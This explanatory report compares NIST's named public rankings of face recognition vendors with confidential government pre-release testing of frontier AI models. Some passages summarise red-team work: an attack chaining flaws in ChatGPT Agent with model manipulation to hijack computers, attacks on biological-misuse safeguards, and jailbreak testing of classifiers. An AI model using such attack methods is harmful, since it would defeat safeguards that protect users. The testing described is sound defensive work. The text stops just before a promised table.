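# Public vendor rankings versus confidential reporting in government AI testing

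## What are the two ways a government can report an AI test?

Government AI testing is the measurement of artificial intelligence products by a public agency rather than by the companies that build or sell them. The agency can publish a named ranking, which is a table that identifies each participant and orders them by score, or it can report confidentially, giving its findings only to the developer and selected officials. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a part in both.

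NIST's face verification test is an example of public reporting. It names vendors in a table of more than 350 algorithms that any customer, rival or journalist can look up. Iris ID, a company that sells identity-checking technology, recently entered the test for the first time. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the company's best result was 112th place, with an error rate of 0.0108, in a category that compares photographs taken at border crossings.

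The number has an exact meaning. Verification software compares two photographs and computes a score for how alike the faces are. If the score reaches a threshold, T, the software declares a match. It can go wrong in two ways, which Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT?* defines as follows:

- False match rate at T = impostor pairs scoring at or above T ÷ all impostor pairs
- False non-match rate at T = genuine pairs scoring below T ÷ all genuine pairs

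A company could make either error rate look good by moving the threshold, which would make the other rate worse. NIST prevents this by setting every algorithm's threshold so that one impostor pair in a million gets through, then ranking the algorithms by their false non-match rates. Iris ID's rate of 0.0108 means that its software failed to recognise about 108 of every 10,000 genuine pairs.

A developer might finish a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and plan to release it the next month. Government testers get early access to check whether the model can help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. They report their findings to the developer but not to its customers. The developer may then strengthen the model's safeguards before releasing it.

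Pre-deployment testing has presidential backing in the United States. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

### The testers

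NIST is a non-regulatory measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce. A NIST presentation on biometrics lists "non-regulatory" among the agency's qualities, alongside "rigorous" and "unbiased". NIST has run face recognition tests since the 1990s, and anyone anywhere may enter. The tests were called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023, when NIST split them into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which deals with identity, and a companion programme for other kinds of image analysis. NIST says the tests are meant to help government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use the technology. Agencies that buy it need to know which product got which score.

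A different unit of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handles frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name CAISI on 3 June 2025, MeriTalk reported. On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By 28 October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) referred to the "recently renamed" Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

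The order's new term, Super Intelligence, means whatever federal law already meant by artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The unit's own web page uses both of its names, with CAISSI at the top and "CAISI" in a headline further down. From here on, this report calls the unit CAISI, whatever the date.

CAISI's task is closer to protecting national security than to advising buyers. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten the country, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works on these tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. It also compares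 American systems with those of adversaries, so not all of its measurements concern dangers.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four early priorities for the institute's tests: abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. It describes the tests as an early warning system for governments and companies.

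None of these bodies can license or ban a product. Ministers wrote that the British institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Lutnick told an awards ceremony in May 2025, a week before the American institute was renamed, "We're not going to regulate it." Other parts of a government may be able to stop a sale, but a testing body has only its findings, so the choice of who sees them is unusually important.

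### What a tester can reach

A tester's access to a model depends on how the developer distributes it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service.

A government doesn't need anyone's permission to examine an open-weight model once it is released. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI then published an assessment that identified it by name. After a closed model is released, testers can do some of the same work by using the service as customers, though the developer still controls what the service lets them do. Before release, testers depend on the developer for access to either kind of model.

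Release also matters more for open-weight models. A developer can quickly withdraw a closed model or add a safeguard to it, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A warning from testing could keep such a model off other people's computers only if it came before release, and the developer can decline to take part in testing at that stage.

### Five choices about disclosure

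"Public" and "confidential" sound like two positions of one switch. An agency in fact makes at least five separate choices about a result.

The most visible difference is whether the report names the participants. NIST has long named them in its face recognition tests, whether or not they are specialist firms. The March 2020 edition names Acer, Intel's research group and a Russian university among the developers with new results (NIST, 2020).

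Reports also differ in how much detail they give. An agency can publish a single grade, a score for each task, or a full account of how testers got a model to do something dangerous. A single overall rank can hide a weakness that more detailed results would show. An algorithm from the American company ROC came fourth in NIST's comparison of police booking photographs and fifth in the border category, but 14th when one of the photographs showed a face turned at least 45 degrees from the camera.

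A government also chooses when to report. NIST can report quickly. In a fingerprint test, the Japanese company NEC signed its participation agreement on 4 June 2026, and NIST's *FRIFTE E1N Report Card* (2026) dates both the end of testing and the current version of the report to 18 June. For a frontier model, the important date is the release, because a report that arrives afterward can no longer change the product people receive and can only inform those who already have it. Delay may also make a finding safer to share, if the developer uses the time to fix the weakness.

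An agency must also decide who receives the result. It can share the result beyond one company without making it public, for example with other ministries, allied governments, power grid operators or outside researchers. The British policy paper promised to "appropriately share" findings with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public, but "appropriately" doesn't specify who would receive which findings.

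Reporting rules also differ in who decides whether results are published, and when. Suppose ten developers take the same test, each can choose after seeing its score whether the agency publishes it, and only the five best agree. The published scores would be accurate, but they would make the industry look better than it is. A rule that binds every developer before the results exist avoids this. NEC, for instance, signed its agreement two weeks before its test was complete. The decision may rest with the agency alone, with the developer, or with a senior official who took no part in the testing.

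The two opening cases differ on all five.

| Choice | Iris ID in NIST's face test | A developer with an unreleased frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tester name the participant? | Yes, to everyone | Only to those who receive the report |
| How much detail does the tester give? | Error rates and ranks for several kinds of photograph | Possibly far more, including weaknesses that the developer could repair |
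| When does the result come out? | With an update of a continuing public report | Before the product's release, to its recipients only |
| Who receives it? | Anyone | The developer and selected officials |
| Who decides? | NIST, under terms that the company accepts on entry | The agency and the developer, under a voluntary agreement |

A public ranking and a confidential report each combine several choices, and an agency could combine those choices differently. It could name a developer and say only that it had tested the model. It could publish a detailed finding without the name, or hold back a named finding until the developer had fixed the fault. The table also shows that a confidential report may give a few people much more information than a public score gives everyone.

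An agency can keep its test questions secret and still publish every score. Both kinds of testing need sequestered data, which the tester keeps from participants so that they cannot train their products on it. Face recognition companies send NIST their software in encrypted form, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies cannot see. Tests of frontier models need the same precaution because a model can memorize a widely circulated test.

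### Accuracy and danger

The strongest reason to treat the two cases differently is what the tests measure. A face matcher has one job, which is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. NIST already knows the right answer for each pair, so it can count the mistakes, and a product that makes fewer mistakes is better.

Even poor test results for face recognition software are fairly safe to publish. In December 2019 NIST reported its tests of nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images. Most algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. False matches were most common for people from West and East Africa and East Asia and least common for people from Eastern Europe. The results alerted buyers to a defect and showed developers what to fix. An impostor might conceivably have learned which product to try to fool,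 but the report did not give anyone a new technical skill. People who object to face recognition because it works well, especially in the hands of the police, object to how it is used, and a published error rate does not teach anyone how to build it.

A high score on a test for dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could help cause serious harm, is both an achievement and a warning. The knowledge that lets a model help a chemist make a medicine may also let it help someone else make a poison. Executive Order 14409 similarly frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

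DualChem, a chemistry test released in October 2026, shows how hard such a score is to interpret. The testing company Scale AI built it in partnership with CAISI. Its 600 questions cover topics such as molecular design and synthesis, many of them with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%, FedScoop reported. That score might persuade a drug company to buy the model but worry a security official, especially because the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

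Accuracy also measures only part of the danger. Officials want to know a model's uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could already do. A model might answer hard questions correctly and still give a novice little practical help in a laboratory, or it might know a great deal but refuse to share it. Knowledge, uplift and the strength of the safeguards are separate quantities, and a single rank would hide the differences between them. Methods for measuring uplift are still being developed. On 24 November 2026, CAISI asked for public comment on draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with responses due by 22 February.

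A low score is harder to interpret for a frontier model than for a face matcher. A face matcher that does badly on millions of photographs is a poor matcher, but a frontier model that does badly on a hacking test may lack the skill or may have skill that the testers failed to draw out. The British policy paper acknowledged that evaluators can underestimate a system and that tests may not reveal the limits of what it can do. A government that published a low hacking score might therefore mislead people about what the model can do, even if the score was accurate.

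### The considerations on each side

Publishing a test's results may bring accountability and market discipline, which is pressure on a company to improve because buyers, investors or rivals respond to the results. But it may also create an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information, if the findings help someone carry out an attack or choose a model for one. Developers who now voluntarily hand over unreleased models may stop, or allow less access, if they expect the agency to publish the results. Companies may also use an official score for capability advertising, which means promoting how powerful a product is, much as ROC (2025) promoted its NIST result as first among Western vendors and third in the world.

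## How does NIST test vendors and publish their names and scores?

A company that enters NIST's face recognition tests agrees to publication before it has a score. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous participation and states that NIST "will publish all results obtained" on the internet, with the organisation's name. This form covers the 1:N track, in which software searches for one face among many. Iris ID entered the 1:1 track, in which software compares two photographs.

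NIST notifies the company of its results, but the agreement gives the company no right to approve or veto the report. A company can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives its software, so it cannot quietly pull out later to avoid a poor score.

These terms are older than the 2021 form. NIST's *The Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC 2017)* (2017), the entry form for a contest with prizes from a US intelligence research agency, has almost the same clauses on anonymity and publication. NIST also kept its participation and submission procedures when it dropped the FRVT name, according to *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page the agency has since updated.

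### One submission, step by step

Entry is free, and companies, universities and research institutes from any country can apply. The 2021 form asks for two contacts, one with authority to commit the organisation and one who knows the software in detail, though they may be the same person. The applicant must send the signed paper original by post with business cards attached, and NIST rejects applications from generic email addresses such as Gmail. NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) add in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that the organisation needs a real presence on the web and that the name on the software must represent whoever submitted it. A named ranking depends on these checks, because a firm that could enter under an invented name could test its software in secret and acknowledge only the good results.

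The company sends its software as a compiled library, which is a file of machine instructions that NIST can run without seeing the source code. The company encrypts the file and signs it with a digital key. The agreement that makes the company's score public also requires NIST to protect the library as proprietary business information, to use it only for the agreed test and for reruns that correct errors, and to get written permission before giving it to any third party.

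The software NIST tests must be stable, but it need not be on sale or in use. A highly ranked company may not sell the version that NIST tested, so buyers still have to ask whether it does.

Testing then goes through five stages, according to Grother and colleagues. A submission has to complete each stage before moving to the next.

1. **Validation.** NIST runs the library on a set of images that the developer has already processed, and checks that both computers give identical outputs. This shows only that the software works the same way at NIST as it did at home. If the outputs differ, the developer can fix the library or ask NIST to carry on regardless.
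2. **Timing.** NIST measures how fast the software runs. If it is too slow, NIST stops and asks for a faster version.
3. **Full evaluation.** NIST runs the software on its sequestered photographs and records the similarity scores.
4. **Report generation.** NIST works out error rates for whole datasets, for kinds of image and for population groups, along with running times and memory use.
5. **Publication.** NIST puts the report and its tables on the web.

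NIST gives developers no training images from its test sets, and it forbids their software to adapt to the photographs it processes. The software also may not contact a server or use anything but the computer's main memory without explicit permission. Software with a network connection could send the secret photographs back to its developer. If NIST detects such an attempt, it will stop all of that organisation's tests and delete its reports, and it may disclose the violation.

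The whole process can take a couple of weeks, as it did for NEC's fingerprint software. NIST finished validating that software four days after it arrived, according to the NIST report card. In the face tests, NIST rebuilds the report whenever another algorithm finishes, according to Grother and colleagues. A company's row therefore stays in the report as NIST adds newer competitors.

Some software is left out of the results table. When a library crashes, NIST emails the developer any diagnostic information it has and asks for a repaired version. When a library is too slow, NIST does not post results, but it reserves the right to report that it received the software and that the software could not complete the test. For the 1:N track, NIST (2019) also required developers to show high accuracy in the 1:1 track before they could enter. "All results" therefore means all results from software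 that ran properly and, in the 1:N track, had already proved fairly accurate. The ranking also leaves out every company that chose not to enter.

### Why developers must wait four months

A developer can send a new algorithm to the main face tracks once every four calendar months. Grother and colleagues say this limit is meant to save NIST computing time and to slow developers' tuning of their products to the test data.

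Developers can tune to data they never see. Suppose a company builds 100 equally good versions of an algorithm. Each would fail on an average of 200 out of 100,000 genuine pairs, but different versions would fail on different photographs. By chance, the error counts would typically vary by about 14 either way, and the luckiest version would make only about 165 errors. If the company could test all 100, it could submit that version as its product and appear to have cut its errors by more than a sixth without improving anything. At one submission every four months, testing them all would take 33 years.

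New photographs also help, because a vendor whose lead came from luck on the old ones is unlikely to keep it. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported that NIST suspended its face and iris tests until 8 September 2025 to update its computers and bring in new datasets.

### How to read one company's score

NIST ranks algorithms by their false non-match rates at the same false match rate, which is one in a million in the border category. Each algorithm needs its own threshold to reach that rate, because companies score similarity on different scales, and a 0.8 from one product may not mean the same as a 0.8 from another.

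According to March 2026 figures from Biometric Update, Iris ID's software rejected 108 in 10,000 genuine pairs. At an automated border gate, each such rejection would mean an honest traveller had to try again or see an officer.

The one-in-a-million rate applies to someone who tries a more or less random passport from a person of the same sex, because each impostor pair shows two people of the same sex who were not chosen for their resemblance. Someone who borrows a lookalike's passport would have better odds.

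Iris ID's rank, 112th among more than 350 algorithms, doesn't show how far its error rate was from the others. Neurotechnology, a biometrics company that competes in the same test, has published its own reading of the NIST table. In October 2026, its *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) put the lowest error rate in the border category at 0.28% and the median at 4.70%, with one algorithm listed for each developer. Iris ID's 1.08% is nearly four times the lowest rate in those later figures but less than a quarter of the median. A buyer could reasonably find this comparison more useful than the rank.

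### Why adjacent ranks can be noise

Suppose algorithm A fails on 200 of 100,000 genuine comparisons and algorithm B fails on 220. A ranks higher, with an error rate of 0.20% against 0.22%. But another 100,000 photographs of the same kind would have given slightly different counts.

If errors occur independently, the typical chance variation in a count is about its square root. For the difference between two counts from separate samples, the calculation is:

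standard error = √(200 + 220) ≈ 20.5

The observed gap of 20 errors per 100,000 is about one standard error. A 95% interval for B's true disadvantage runs from about −20 to +60 errors, so B might well be the better algorithm.

NIST tests both algorithms on the same photographs, however, which can make the comparison more precise. Pairs that both algorithms get wrong don't show which one is better. Suppose both fail on 180 pairs, A alone fails on 20, and B alone fails on 40. The standard error falls to √60, or about 7.7, and the same gap of 20 looks real. If they fail together on only 50 pairs, the standard error is about 18 and the gap could easily be chance. Someone who sees only the two totals cannot tell these cases apart. But several photographs of one person may all cause errors for the same reason, which makes the results less certain than the formula implies.

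More data makes it easier to tell two vendors apart. If one made 2,000 errors in a million comparisons and the other made 2,200, the gap would be about three standard errors even on separate samples. But the leading companies have very similar error rates. For police booking photographs, Neurotechnology gives a lowest error rate of 0.20% and a median of 0.44%. If all 451 developers in the table have a result there, about 225 of them are within 0.24 percentage points of each other. The average gap between neighbours is then roughly one error in 100,000 comparisons, which is so much smaller than the gap in the invented example that even a million comparisons would not reliably separate most of them.

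An agency can deal with this by printing the uncertainty next to the score. NIST's iris recognition leaderboard shows a 90% confidence interval after each miss rate, and NIST cautions that some apparent trends in its results may come from random variation. The testers' own equipment can also affect a ranking. After NIST moved the iris tests to a newer operating system in September 2025, it found that software ran more slowly on identical hardware. It marked the speed figures for later submissions as provisional while it looked for the cause.

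### Why ranks change between datasets

NIST currently reports 1:1 results for six kinds of comparison. The table gives the lowest and median error rates as Neurotechnology read them on 19 October 2026.

| Photographs compared | False match rate allowed | Lowest false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two booking photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two booking photographs at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
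| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the angle of the face differing by at least 45 degrees | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The photographs differ in ways that affect the software's accuracy. Police take booking photographs in controlled conditions, and everyone in that dataset is an adult from the United States. Border officers use webcams, often in a hurry and sometimes with strong light behind the traveller, and their subjects come from more than 100 countries. Nobody supervises kiosk photographs. Many of the faces tilt downwards, some are partly outside the frame, and other people may be standing in the background. Kiosk photographs produce by far the most errors, even though NIST allows ten times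 as many false matches for them as for border photographs.

An algorithm can handle one of these difficulties well and another badly. Neurotechnology's product had an error rate of 0.19% when it compared visa and border photographs, not far behind the best rate of 0.14%. When the angle of the face differed by at least 45 degrees, its error rate rose to 0.96%, four times the best rate. Biometric Update reported that in the July 2025 results, a new algorithm from Viante came first for angled faces and second in the other three border categories. Paravision, an American vendor, came second for booking photographs and third for angled faces, but made the top ten in only six of eight categories.

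NIST's results therefore have no single best face matcher. A police force and an airport could sensibly choose different products after reading the same report. A company can also choose which of its ranks to mention.

### Results that the public gets late or not at all

NIST's rule for publishing results has varied between tests. The clearest example is its face morphing track. A morph is an image that blends photographs of two people so that it resembles both. If one of them obtains a passport with that picture, the other may be able to travel on it. In 2018 NIST invited developers to submit software that detects morphs.

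The entry form for that track, NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2018), also bars anonymous participation. But it commits NIST only to sharing results and names "back to participating organizations", though NIST may also share them in meetings, conferences, workshops or journals. It does not mention internet publication, which NIST promises in the 2021 form for the 1:N track. Under the 2018 wording, NIST could have shared companies' scores with their rivals without making them public.

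NIST did publish results, but more than a year after the track opened to submissions in late June 2018. The first public report, a draft for comment released on 17 September 2019, gave results for five algorithms on 12 datasets (NIST, 2020). NIST later added accuracy tables to its website.

The morphing results are now about as open as the rest. NIST's *FATE MORPH* has a public table of every algorithm in the track, which the agency last updated on 9 January 2026 to add an entry from the German company secunet. The table shows the share of morphs each algorithm misses when it wrongly flags three in 1,000 genuine photographs. A second table shows how often ordinary face recognition algorithms accept both of the people in a morph.

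NIST has even named companies whose products are vulnerable to morphs. In May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST showed graphs for Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported that the products' general accuracy had improved greatly over seven years, but their resistance to morphs had improved little if at all. Poor resistance to morphs is closer to a security weakness than an ordinary error rate is, yet NIST still named the companies. The morphing track therefore shows that NIST can write a more private rule, but it is poor evidence that NIST keeps such results private.

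NIST's test of face recognition in video had a confidential stage by design. Each developer could enter one algorithm in the first phase, after which NIST sent the developers report cards and let them enter up to two algorithms in a second phase. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) schedules a public report only after both phases, in late 2024 or early 2025. Developers could use their private results to fix their software before receiving the scores that would count in public. This order is a useful precedent for both helping developers and informing buyers, although it only works if NIST does publish the report.

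Under the 2019 rules, NIST also moves older scores off the main results page, keeping only those for each developer's two most recent algorithms. The March 2020 report dropped older results from five developers for this reason, including Neurotechnology and the Russian company N-Tech Lab, according to NIST's list of changes. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that an older algorithm missing from the main page might outperform a newer one. Readers can still find the older scores in NIST's archive of earlier reports.

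NIST does not plan to release the working data it produces before it finalizes its results, but it warns companies in its form that federal law may require disclosure.

### AITE, a public test for general AI models

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies much of this design to general AI models. The programme is voluntary and, like the face tests, uses sequestered data. NIST runs it through its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, a different unit from CAISI.

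Outsiders can take part as model providers or data providers. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. A data provider contributes an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do that task. A laboratory could therefore have models tested on its own measurements without releasing those measurements to the companies that train models.

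The first three tasks use vision language models, which take in images and text and produce text. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the tasks and the number of trials in each, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* reports the first model's scores. Lower scores are better in all three tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | Trials | Score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Read an electrical measurement and estimate whether it shows one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
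| Human genome variant curation | Look at a picture of a small region of the genome and decide whether software identified all the listed variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) |
| Public safety event recognition | Look at three frames of video and decide whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) |

A quantum dot is a tiny structure that can hold individual electrons. Researchers now adjust these devices partly by intuition and trial and error. A genome variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence.

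The three scores are on different scales, so the table can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty. The genome score is the easiest to interpret. It gives equal weight to accepting a bad set of variants and rejecting a good one. A coin toss would average 0.5, so the model did slightly worse than guessing. The public safety score gives the two kinds of error different weights and can't be read as a percentage of wrong answers. The upper end of its interval is also more than three times the lower, so two models that scored 0.05 and 0.08 on that test might be equally good, which a ranking alone would not show.

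NIST (2026) says in the AITE road map of 24 July that its leaderboard will name each eligible model and give its scores with measures of uncertainty. The NIST overview goes further, stating that the agency posts results for all submitted systems and names the organisations that submitted them. The road map does not define "eligible". If a model could become ineligible after its developer had seen the score, the leaderboard would have the selection problem that the face recognition agreement avoids. As with face recognition, NIST discloses the scores but not the products. It treats submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category of government information that is not secret but has legal limits on who may handle it, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

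The leaderboard has not yet named any vendor. In mid-August 2026 the results page listed one entry, "Example Model 1", with a submission date of 1 May, before the programme's launch. NIST describes it as an open-source model from autumn 2025 but does not give its real name. No result for an outside developer's model was known by early December.

NIST plans to expand its testing in four phases. It has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations want to take part. In the first phase, NIST accepts very few new tests and models while it practises working with outsiders. The second phase adds a few more and widens the range of subjects, the third adds large numbers of tests and models, and the fourth continues that growth indefinitely. NIST eventually hopes to offer hundreds of tests and run them automatically on leading models from companies, universities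 and open-source projects.

Closed models may be harder to test this way than face recognition software. Face recognition companies give NIST their whole product, which NIST can run on a computer with no outside connection. To test a closed model, NIST would have to send the sequestered images to the developer's machines or persuade the developer to supply the model.

AITE's first tasks do not measure dangerous capabilities, so Defense One's (2026) description of the programme as "focused on AI model safety analysis" could mislead. Spotting a faulty genome reading does not show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and none of the tasks involves breaking into a computer system. NIST also cautions that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new tasks or data. CAISI runs the government's tests for dangerous capabilities under separate agreements with developers.

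## Who sees the results when a government tests an unreleased model?

A face recognition company and its customers can read NIST's publication terms before the company decides whether to enter. Frontier developers also submit their models under agreements, but CAISI has announced those agreements without publishing their text. CAISI's announcements, two full test reports and the companies' own statements show most of how findings reach readers, but not who makes the final decision on publication.

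### The agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each is a memorandum of understanding that gives the government access to major new models before and after release, according to US AISI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI planned to work closely with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

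British testers had started earlier and by spring 2024 had tested one frontier model before its release. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* mentions this test but does not name the model or give a result. They then tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June, and shared their results with the American institute. Anthropic disclosed this in its model card, which a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes. A foreign government could therefore pass findings about an American model to the US government before CAISI had announced its own agreement with the developer.

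On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said these built on its earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI has not said which terms changed.

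Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a developer may review a report, cut passages from it, delay it or veto it. They also can't tell whether CAISI may publish over a developer's objection, or whether all five companies have the same terms.

### The version that testers receive

The developer is the first party that can withhold something, because it chooses what to give the testers. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can more easily measure what a model knows when it doesn't refuse to answer.

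UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists what its testers need for a good test. They want the version of the model that the public will get and a second version that tries to help with any request. They also want to be able to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, talk regularly with the company's engineers, and see the results of the company's own tests.

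Findings from pre-release tests may describe a version of the model that no customer can use. The version of OpenAI's o1 that the US and UK governments tested in late 2024 lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. It also had trouble using software tools, so the testers adapted their own software to help it recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

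Developers can also limit testers' access or refuse it altogether. UK AISI did not have full access to the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in tests it described in July 2026. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testers before its release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

The developer's release date also limits how much testing can be done. UK AISI's 2024 plan had three levels of testing. Light, automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If they showed a worrying increase in ability, testers would spend another week or two examining the model by hand. The deepest tests, with outside experts trying to misuse the model, could take several weeks. A company that offered access ten days before launch would get a shallower report than one that offered it two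 months before.

UK AISI designs its tests and drafts the report before the model arrives. Research directors and outside advisers review the draft, which sets out the methods and the kinds of claims the testers expect to make. This makes it harder to change the method after an unwelcome score, but it doesn't determine which scores the public will see.

### The officials who take part

CAISI shares the testing with other agencies. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. US AISI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than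 ten agencies were taking part. Members work together to develop test methods and red-team systems, which means attacking them to find weaknesses.

In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency read transcripts of the model's attempts at hacking challenges and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model might do in real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

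Several agencies with different jobs can therefore see a confidential finding. An agency that defends government networks might want to warn others about a weakness, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret. CAISI has published no rule on what a taskforce member may do with a finding or who settles such a disagreement.

Some findings may reach far fewer people. CAISI's published mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. If a result is classified, even the developer's own engineers would normally need security clearance to read it. CAISI has not said how many of its tests were classified.

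UK AISI divides its staff into groups with listed members and shows them only what they need for their work. It also uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release test, so that a stray message is less likely to reveal whose model is being tested. The institute shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

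### The report to the developer, and the repairs

In the 2024 tests of o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two governments gave each developer their initial findings before release. But developers may not learn everything. UK AISI wrote in October 2024 that it did not want to reveal its full methods to companies, and that it was still working out how to disclose findings that might concern national security. It also wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests.

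The developer then decides what to fix. The best public evidence that private reports lead to fixes is two company statements from 12 September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and continued testing after the July release. It found two security flaws and at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of misleading the AI model. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, could have let someone take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

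From May to August 2025, UK AISI worked with OpenAI on the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. The testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers its internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and it turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, some to better enforcement of its rules, and some to further training of its filters.

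Anthropic had the two governments test its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The testers received models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with the classifiers' scores during testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched one group of weaknesses and restructured its safeguards in response to another. It was still using a third finding, from an automated attack system, to make improvements when it published the statement.

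Both agencies publicly supported these accounts. CAISI (2025) said that the companies had described "concrete security improvements" resulting from its work. UK AISI said in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its tests had benefited from access to tools and details that the companies do not make public. But both agencies referred readers to the companies' websites for specifics. Even UK AISI's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's statement, not the institute's own.

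The repairs are good evidence that confidential testing can improve a product, especially the one-day fix, which was a quick response to a specific fault. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the companies chose the examples and neither disclosed how many findings it had decided not to act on. The repairs also do not show that the findings had to stay secret permanently, since both companies described them in general terms once most of the fixes were in place.

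### What reached the public in 2024

Customers may first hear of a government test in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's risks and tests. The developer chooses what goes into it. In the o1 card, OpenAI said that the American and British institutes had tested a version of the model but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". The governments published their results on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. They published their results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release.

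These two joint reports are the fullest public accounts of CAISI's pre-deployment tests. The table shows some of their results, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

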